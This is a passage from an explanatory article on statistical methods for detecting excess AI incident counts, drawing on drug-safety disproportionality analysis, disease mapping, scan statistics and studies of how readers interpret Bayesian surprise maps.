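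The ratio and its interval estimate the size of the excess. They show that A's recorded rate is probably between 7% and 32% above the baseline, and that C's could be well below the baseline or almost double it. A surprise of 2.22 bits shows only that the count changed our beliefs a lot. A reader would also need the list of models and their final probabilities to see that our beliefs moved towards a 20% excess.

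The IC is also in bits, but we can't compare it with surprise. Without shrinkage, a 20% excess has an IC of 0.26 whether we expected 10 incidents and recorded 12 or expected 10,000 and recorded 12,000, but surprise would be very different in the two cases.

DuMouchel's full method uses a weighted mixture of two gamma priors, one for ordinary combinations and one for unusual ones, and estimates both from the whole table. This avoids shrinking an extreme ratio too far. With our single prior, the ratio for a region with 20 incidents and an expected count of 2 would drop from 10 to 2.5. A mixture would give more weight to the gamma that makes such a high count more likely, and so would shrink the ratio less. The customary cut-off in drug safety is a lower bound of at least 2, which is much stricter than ours. With our prior, A would need about 445 incidents to reach it.

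### Comparing types of harm without exposure data

Drug-safety databases have no denominators, because nobody reports taking a drug without trouble. Huang and Chakraborty (2025), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*, explain that analysts use the rest of the database as a comparison instead. The expected count for a drug and a reaction is

μ = (reports naming the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

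We could do the same with AI products and types of harm. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents. A chatbot accounts for 100 of them, 200 are privacy breaches, and 40 are privacy breaches by the chatbot. We would expect 100 × 200 / 1,000 = 20 privacy breaches by the chatbot, so it has twice as many as expected.

The proportional reporting ratio is a close relative. It divides the share of privacy breaches among the chatbot's incidents by their share among everyone else's:

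PRR = (40/100) / (160/900) = 2.25

If the chatbot's use doubled, we would expect twice as many incidents of every type, and the PRR would stay at 2.25. It would also stay at 2.25 if journalists became twice as likely to report all of the chatbot's failures. This is a considerable advantage because exposure and reporting rates are the hardest inputs to find for AI.

But the method only shows which harms are unusually common among a product's incidents, not whether the product is dangerous. If a product is three times as likely as its rivals to cause every type of harm, its ratios will all be close to 1. The ratios also depend on each other. If our chatbot had another 300 incidents, all fraud, its 40 privacy breaches would be 10% of its total and its PRR for privacy would fall to 0.56. Privacy would then look like one of its strengths, even though the number of breaches hadn't changed.

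In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) therefore advise against using these ratios to compare drugs. A fair comparison would require the drugs to have equal overall reporting rates and no differences in which reactions people report. Most rankings of AI companies would not meet the same requirement.

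### Smoothed disease maps

The shrunken ratio pulls every region towards the same average. Disease maps often also pull each area towards its neighbours, on the assumption that nearby places have similar risks. If θᵢ is the true ratio in area i, a common model is

log θᵢ = vᵢ + δᵢ

Here vᵢ follows a normal distribution around the average v of the neighbouring areas, with a variance that shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. The other term, δᵢ, is the area's own random difference.

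Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, tested this model on simulated data for 532 small areas in Yorkshire. They raised the risk in some areas and checked whether the model could find them. In one set of simulations, the raw ratios in areas where they had not raised the risk ranged from 0 to 11, while nearly all the smoothed ratios were between 0.9 and 1.1.

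Smoothing also hid much of the real risk. An isolated area with three times the normal risk and about 11 expected cases had an average smoothed ratio of only 1.55. Richardson and colleagues therefore recommend flagging an area when the probability that its true ratio is above 1 exceeds 70% or 80%. When each area with raised risk had about 20 expected cases, the 80% cut-off flagged at least three quarters of those with double the normal risk and about half of those with 1.5 times the normal risk. The average smoothed ratios in these areas were only 1.23 and 1.05, so a map of the ratios alone would have shown very little of the extra risk.

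For our three regions, the gamma(10, 10) prior gives a probability of 99.6% for A, 49% for B and 77% for C. We would flag C with a 70% cut-off but not with an 80% one. These cut-offs come from simulated cancer data in English wards, so anyone using them for AI incidents should test them again.

It is also unclear which regions should count as neighbours for AI harms. Incidents involving an English-language chatbot may be more alike in Ireland and New Zealand than in Ireland and France. Products built on the same underlying model would be natural neighbours. If the neighbours are chosen wrongly, smoothing will attribute one region's problem to others that don't share it.

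### Scan statistics for clusters

Sometimes no single region stands out, but several together do. Martin Kulldorff's scan statistic searches for such clusters by moving a window of varying size across the map. For a window with n incidents and μ expected, out of N in total, it calculates

LR = (n/μ)ⁿ × [ (N − n)/(N − μ) ]^(N − n)

whenever n is greater than μ. This compares the best explanation with a higher rate inside the window to the explanation with the same rate everywhere. The window with the largest LR is the most likely cluster.

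Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in total, and four adjoining regions each have 35 when we expected 25. Each region alone has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 6, which is weak evidence. A window around all four has 140 incidents instead of the expected 100, and an LR of about 3,000.

With so many possible windows, some will have a high LR by chance. Analysts therefore simulate, say, 999 maps with no clusters, search each in the same way and record its highest LR. If 4 of them have a higher maximum than the real map, the real map ranks fifth of the 1,000 and the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This p-value already accounts for the number of windows because the same windows are searched on every map.

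The standard scan statistic requires data on the population at risk. According to the National Cancer Institute's *SaTScan™*, a page on the free software for these tests, one version needs only the cases. It looks for places and times with more cases than the totals for each place and each period would suggest. This version could detect a sudden run of voice-cloning scams in two countries without any exposure data, but not a country where the rate is always high. It would just as readily detect a rise in reports caused by a local newspaper campaign.

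### Where surprise has an advantage

Bayesian surprise is most useful when the candidate models are very different. For a chatbot's monthly counts, one model might predict a steady rate, another a peak during school exams, and a third a jump after each new release. No single ratio can compare these models, because each has its own expected count. Surprise combines all three into a single score, which we can use to choose which of hundreds of products to look at first.

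Surprise also behaves differently when data arrive continuously. Suppose A has 240 incidents every year for three years, we expect 200 each year, and we carry our beliefs over from one year to the next.

| Year | Surprise that year (bits) | Shrunken ratio so far | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1.20 | 1.12 |

The surprise fades as we come to expect A's higher rate, while the evidence for the excess gets stronger each year. An analyst who reads new alerts every week would be glad not to see the same one again. But a regulator who looked only at the latest surprise scores would conclude that A had returned to normal, when A still had 20% more recorded incidents than expected. A monitoring system should use surprise to flag changes and a ratio to track unresolved problems.

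The shrunken ratio seems the better choice for a table of countries or products at one point in time. It is easier to calculate and explain, it gives the size of the excess, and it doesn't give a region a high score for being normal.

### False alarms from many comparisons

A table of 60 countries and 5 types of harm has 300 cells. If every cell is normal and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect about 15. A's count of 240 has a probability of about 0.3%, which is fairly strong evidence if A is the only region we examine. Among 300 equally large cells, we would expect about one count that high by chance.

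Surprise has no standard threshold, but we can set one by simulation:

1. Draw a random count for every region from the baseline model, including any uncertainty about exposure.
2. Score these counts in the same way as the real ones, and record the highest score among regions with more incidents than expected.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the score that only 5% of the simulated maps exceed.

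With 100 regions, 200 expected incidents in each, and the models and priors of the worked example, the threshold is about 3 bits, so A's 2.22 bits would not reach it. Even when nothing is wrong, more than a quarter of maps would contain at least one region with 240 or more incidents. The threshold will be too low if real incidents come in clusters, as scams do, but the simulated ones don't.

This approach guards against even one false alarm, which may be too strict if checking an alarm is cheap. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the share of flagged regions that are actually normal. Huang and Chakraborty estimate it from the posterior probabilities:

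estimated false discovery rate = sum of P(no excess) over the flagged regions / number of flagged regions

Suppose the five most suspicious regions have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 16% of having no excess. If we flag the first four, the average is 4.25%. Adding the fifth, which has the same probability as A in the worked example, raises it to 6.6%. With a limit of 5%, we would stop at four. Bayesian surprise already requires these probabilities, so a surprise map could use this rule without extra work. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the models and priors used.

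Methods that aim for the same false discovery rate can flag very different numbers of drug-reaction combinations. Huang and Chakraborty applied six methods to US reports on six statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and 1,491 types of reaction, all with a target false discovery rate of at most 5%. A likelihood-ratio test flagged 402 combinations, DuMouchel's method 762 and the information component 909. Their own two models, which share information between similar drugs, flagged 1,388 and 1,394. In simulations where the drugs had similar side effects, their approach sometimes found at least twice as many true signals as the other methods, with few false ones. Nobody knows how many of the 1,394 combinations flagged in the real data are true signals.

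They also point out that the usual cut-offs, a lower bound above 2 for DuMouchel's ratio or above 0 for the information component, do not guarantee any particular false discovery rate. Some analysts require several measures to agree. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for example, counts a signal as high-confidence only if it passes four tests. This removes some flukes, but all four tests use the same reports, so it does little to prevent false signals caused by publicity or duplicate reports.

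### What flagged counts have meant in drug safety

Drug regulators have used these methods for decades on data with many of the same faults as AI incident records. The US drug-safety database held over 29 million reports by 2024, and like the AI databases it depends on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it.

Publicity affects these reports too. After cerivastatin, a statin that caused fatal muscle breakdown, was withdrawn, reports of the same problem with other statins increased. Cutroneo and colleagues call this a "ripple effect", but note that recent studies have found publicity to be less of a problem for signal detection than people once thought. This may not hold for AI incidents, because most of them reach a database only through news coverage, whereas doctors and patients can report a drug reaction that never makes the news.

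Flagged counts have turned out to estimate risk poorly. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation between reporting ratios and the relative risks from proper studies as moderate to weak. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) discusses two such comparisons. One selected drugs at random and found only a weak correlation with systematic reviews. The other found a significant correlation, but it used 15 reactions that had already led European regulators to act, and the method will look better if we test it only on problems that turned out to be real.

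Loke and colleagues also checked what happened to 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published between 2017 and 2021, and found no study that confirmed any of them. A later study of one, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, found no link between the drugs and adverse birth outcomes. Most of the others may be false alarms or real dangers, and patients can't tell which. Some follow-up studies may not have been finished by June 2023, when the search took place.

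Regulators follow up their own signals more consistently. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, according to Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences. About 74% came from monitoring the EU's database of suspected reactions. EMA's safety committee assessed 71 confirmed signals, of which EMA had validated 39 and national regulators the rest. The assessments led to changes in the product information for 32 signals and a recommendation to continue routine monitoring for 14. Only about 3% of the potential signals EMA reviewed were validated by EMA and reached the committee, but nearly half of all the signals the committee assessed led to a change.

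A plausible suspicion can take years to resolve. After the painkiller rofecoxib left the market because it raised the risk of heart disease, doctors worried that celecoxib, a similar drug, did too. A ten-year trial with about 24,000 patients eventually established that celecoxib's cardiovascular risk was comparable to that of older painkillers such as ibuprofen.

According to Cutroneo and colleagues, the method works best for rare, serious reactions that are often caused by drugs, such as a particular dangerous heart rhythm. It is much less useful for heart attacks or cancer, which are common without the drug. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably harms that could hardly happen without it, such as a deepfake video call impersonating an executive. Reports of ordinary fraud or bad medical advice would be much harder to interpret.

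The calculation is so easy that anyone can download the US data and run hundreds of comparisons in an afternoon. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) warn that the many resulting papers cause unjustified alarm and hide the true signals. They promote a guideline for reporting such studies more clearly. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), who work for the drug company Takeda, welcome the guideline in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, but reply that better reporting won't remove the noise in the data. Both groups are probably right. AI incident data are just as easy to download, so the same problems could arise there.

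Before drug regulators act on a flagged count, they check whether the problem is already known, remove duplicates and read the reports for other explanations. Outside researchers often can't do this because, for privacy reasons, the US database does not publish the written accounts of each case. AI incident databases link to the news articles behind their entries, so anyone who finds an unexpected count can read the cases before announcing it. For region C in the worked example, that would mean reading the articles on only five incidents.

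## What readers take from a surprise map

An analyst can look up the counts and models behind a surprise score, but a member of the public may see only the map's colours. Researchers seem to have run just one experiment on what ordinary readers do with them.

### The 2023 experiment

Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison (2023), in *Taken By Surprise?*, recruited 300 people online and gave each of them one of three maps of US counties:

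- The ordinary map coloured each county by its rate.
- The surprise map coloured each county by its signed surprise.
- The muted map showed rates, but blended the colours together where surprise was low.

The maps used real rates of COVID-19 vaccination or poverty, but the instructions described them as sales figures. In a 30-person pilot that used undisguised vaccination data, many comments had reflected political views instead of the map.

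After a short tutorial, half of the participants picked the five best-performing counties and the other half picked the five worst. Both halves also wrote about where they would focus their marketing. With two datasets, three maps and two tasks, each group had 25 people. Ndlovu and colleagues then compared the rates, populations and surprise scores of the chosen counties.

Ndlovu's (2023) thesis, *Evaluating the Influence of Surprise and Suppression Techniques in Map Visualizations*, gives the full results. The table lists the statistically significant differences from the ordinary map.

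| Readers looked for | Counties chosen on the surprise map | Counties chosen on the muted map |
|---|---|---|
| Highest vaccination rates | Larger populations, higher surprise | Higher rates, higher surprise |
| Lowest vaccination rates | Less extreme rates, larger populations, more surprisingly low | Less extreme rates, larger populations, more surprisingly low |
| Highest poverty rates | Less extreme rates, larger populations | No clear difference |
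| Lowest poverty rates | No clear difference | Larger populations, more surprisingly low |

Of these tasks, looking for the highest poverty rates is probably the most similar to looking for dangerous AI systems. Readers of the surprise map chose counties with less poverty and more people than readers of the ordinary map did. That may be sensible, since an extreme rate in a tiny county is often due to chance. But the counties they chose were no more surprising, so the map did not achieve its main purpose. Ndlovu suggests that the skewed distribution of poverty rates may explain the weaker results for that dataset.

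The study's main evidence for surprise maps is readers' preference for large populations. The funnel formula partly builds in this preference by giving populous counties stronger colours. Readers who just picked the darkest counties would have produced the same result without understanding what surprise meant.

The p-values also overstate the evidence. The reported effect sizes imply that the tests treated the about 350 to 390 county choices in each task as independent, although each person made five of them. In the worst case, a person's five choices carry no more information than one, and we should divide each test statistic by √5. The statistic for population in the highest-poverty task would then drop from 3.4 to 1.5 and no longer be significant. The largest effect, on rates in the lowest-vaccination task, would drop from 11.1 to 4.9 and remain clearly significant.

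On all three maps in the experiment, hovering over a county showed its rate, population and surprise, so nobody saw surprise entirely on its own. Some participants used all three figures well, but many relied on only one or two. One wrote, "I didn't pay much attention to the surprise metric." Others assumed that dark green meant high sales, but on the surprise map it meant higher sales than expected. Some were also drawn to counties that covered a large area.

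The experiment doesn't show whether surprise maps help people judge risk. The tasks had no correct answer that took chance into account, and Ndlovu and colleagues did not measure how dangerous participants thought a place was. The experiment also used a story about sales, which avoided the strong opinions that a public map of AI incidents would probably provoke, especially if it named companies.

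### Letting readers adjust the models

The scores in the experiment compared each county with the whole country. *SurpriseSync*, a poster by Ndlovu, Shrestha and colleagues about a prototype, shows why a narrower comparison can be useful. Colorado's counties look much the same under a national model but differ clearly under a model of Colorado alone.

*SurpriseExplora*, a later tool from the same group, lets users change the area a model covers and adjust its settings on screen. It links the map to a funnel plot, where users can adapt the model to outliers or skewed data. The group demonstrated the tool with three use cases and asked visualisation researchers and practitioners to review it, but left experiments with non-experts for future work, so we don't yet know whether the public would find it helpful or confusing.

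Similar controls would be useful for AI incidents. A reader could compare a country's chatbot incidents with the world average, then with its neighbours. But a company could choose whichever baseline made its product look best. In the Waymo example, Phoenix was below expectation on one reasonable baseline and well above it on another. The SurpriseSync poster suggests dragging the colour scale to emphasise low-surprise counties "to tell a story". A public map should therefore open with fixed default settings and print the current settings on any exported image.

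### Harm that is large but expected

The main objection to publishing surprise alone is that it hides large but expected harm. In an invented example, four driver assistance systems operate for a year, the normal rate is 2 injuries per million miles, and every injury reaches the database. We score each system with the "own rate" model from earlier, which has a prior of 0.2, and colour it only if belief in the normal rate falls below its initial 80%.

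| System | Million miles | Injuries | Expected | Injuries per million miles (95% interval) | Belief in normal rate | Surprise (bits) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) | 99% | 0.26 | Blank |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 4.0 (2.9 to 5.4) | 2% | 2.16 | Dark red |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 (0.5 to 14.4) | 82% | 0.00 | Blank |
| 4 | Unknown | 60 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Blank, unless marked |

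System 1 has 50 times as many injuries as System 2, but it is blank on the surprise map because its injury rate is normal. An investigator looking for a fault should start with System 2, whose rate is above normal. But bringing System 2 down to the normal rate would prevent only about 20 injuries a year, while cutting System 1's injuries by just 5% would prevent 100. Anyone deciding where they can prevent the most harm needs the count as well as the surprise score.

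A normal rate may also be unacceptable. If every system became twice as dangerous and the analyst recalculated the normal rate from the new data, the map would look much the same.

Correll and Heer acknowledge that surprise maps promote outliers "at the expense of means and modes". They justify this by assuming that analysts will also look at ordinary maps, and that the surprising points are often the most useful. They accept that these assumptions don't hold for every task.

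This reply is good for a professional who has both maps open but less convincing for the public. Correll admitted on Data Stories that the paper had "punted" on the question of a general audience. He advised always showing the data next to the surprise map, or using surprise only to guide attention. Heer suggested telling readers where to look first, then giving them the underlying figures.

In the 2023 experiment, some readers ignored figures they could have seen by hovering. A second map would be even easier to miss, and a newspaper could reproduce the surprise map without it. The Guardian has already called an editor's commentary on 108 incidents a "study", so it would be unwise to rely on newspapers to keep the context.

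### What a public map should display

Showing the count and the surprise score in the same picture would be safer. For example, each country or product could be a circle, with its area proportional to the number of incidents and its colour showing surprise. System 1 would then be a huge white circle with a dark outline, and System 2 a small red one. Circles would also stop countries with a lot of land from dominating the map. This design would need testing, because readers might still notice only the size or only the colour.

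Each circle should come with the following information, either on the map or one click away:

- The number of recorded incidents in a stated period.
- The rate per unit of exposure, with its 95% interval.
- The signed surprise, with the belief in the normal rate before and after the data.
- The models and priors, the source of the normal rate, and any allowance for errors in exposure or reporting.
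- The range of scores that each colour covers.
- A distinct mark, with a reason, if the data are too poor to score.

The period a map covers matters because a running total can only go up. *Visualization Tool* (2025), a paper on COVID-19 data, describes experiments by Padilla and colleagues with over 2,500 people. Charts with cumulative scales generally made people think the risk was higher, while charts of weekly cases produced more varied judgements. A map of all AI incidents since 2018 could likewise make readers think the risk is higher.

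Few readers will know what a bit of surprise is, so the map should also include an explanation of each result in words. For System 2, the text could read, "This system had 40 injuries, compared with about 20 expected at the normal rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference."

The colour ranges can also change the message. System 2 looks like one of the worst on the map if the darkest red starts at 2 bits, but moderate if it starts at 4. *Exploropleth* (2025) presents a tool for comparing ways of grouping values into colours, and shows that different groupings of the same data can produce very different maps. It also reports interviews with 16 mapping experts about how the tool could help them make better maps.

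The interval is harder to draw. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested five ways of showing uncertainty on a map. They excluded surprise maps because these change the quantity shown. They asked 137 people to find a digit hidden among about 1,000 coloured dots, as in a test for colour blindness. Each dot represented a region with an uncertain value. A good design would make the digit harder to see as the uncertainty grew, because the pattern was then more likely to be due to chance.

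When the intensity of the colour showed uncertainty, people saw the digit about as often as they did on an ordinary map, however uncertain the values were. A muted palette like the one in the 2023 experiment hid too much. At the highest uncertainty, it hid the digit completely, even when the difference was large enough to pass a statistical test.

Pixel maps worked better. They divide each region into small cells and colour each cell with a value drawn at random from the region's plausible range, so uncertain regions look speckled. The digit faded roughly as a statistical test would suggest, although it was still too visible when uncertainty was high and not visible enough when it was low. On a pixel map of injury rates, System 1 would be almost a solid colour and System 3 a mixture of very different colours. The result is a good reason to try pixels for the map of rates, although reading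 a digit is much simpler than interpreting an incident map.

### Why "no data" and "no surprise" must look different

Systems 1, 3 and 4 would all be blank on a simple surprise map, but for different reasons. There is strong evidence that System 1's rate is normal, too little evidence to tell whether System 3's is, and no mileage figure for System 4. Correll and Heer's unemployment map shows the first two cases in the same colour, because its white counties have either ordinary rates or too few people for their rates to be interesting.

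How reassuring a blank is depends on how likely we would be to notice a problem. At the normal rate, System 3 would have 4 or more injuries in about 2% of years, so 4 would be a reasonable threshold for concern. If its true rate were double the normal one, it would still reach 4 in only one year in seven, so a blank tells us very little about System 3. For System 1, a doubling would mean about 4,000 injuries, which we would easily notice.

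A count of zero can be even more misleading. Suppose a country has 10 million chatbot users and the normal rate is 2 recorded incidents per million, so we expect 20. If the database has none, the probability of this at the normal rate is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. The country would be dark blue and look like the safest place on the map. But the database's editors may be unable to read the local press. If this made incidents there one-twentieth as likely to be recorded as elsewhere, we would expect only one, and the chance of seeing none would be 37%. Without some evidence about reporting, the map should mark the country as impossible to score.

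CensusMapper offers a partial precedent. Its ordinary maps shade areas where few households returned the census form, and show the return rate when the user hovers over them. Its surprise map of child poverty instead gives these areas less weight, which makes poor data look like an ordinary result. An incident map should give poor data less weight and also shade it.

Grey diagonal stripes could mark missing or unreliable data, as long as the colour scale doesn't use grey. Places with usable data but too few expected incidents could have a dotted outline. Plain white could then mark only the places where we would probably have noticed a problem if there were one.

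Marking where data are uncertain may make people trust a map less. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 161 Americans six maps each and asked how well words such as "accurate" and "honest" described them. About half of the participants saw maps with blurred circles where the data were uncertain, and their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 63% lower than those of the other participants. Trust fell further as more of the map became uncertain, but maps with mostly low uncertainty were not trusted significantly less than maps that showed no uncertainty.

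Ratings dropped most for words about accuracy, such as "error-free" and "correct". Ratings for "fair" and "honest" did not differ significantly. This is fairly encouraging, because people should have less confidence in a map with poor data, and the marks did not clearly make them doubt the mapmaker's honesty. Srivastava and colleagues assigned the uncertainty levels artificially, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would lower their trust by the right amount for real data.

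Marking missing mileage differently from a normal rate also gives companies less reason to withhold their data. If the two looked the same, a company with a poor safety record could keep its place on the map blank by not publishing its mileage. With a striped circle and the label "60 injuries, mileage not published", System 4 would no longer look safe, and readers would know which figure to ask for.
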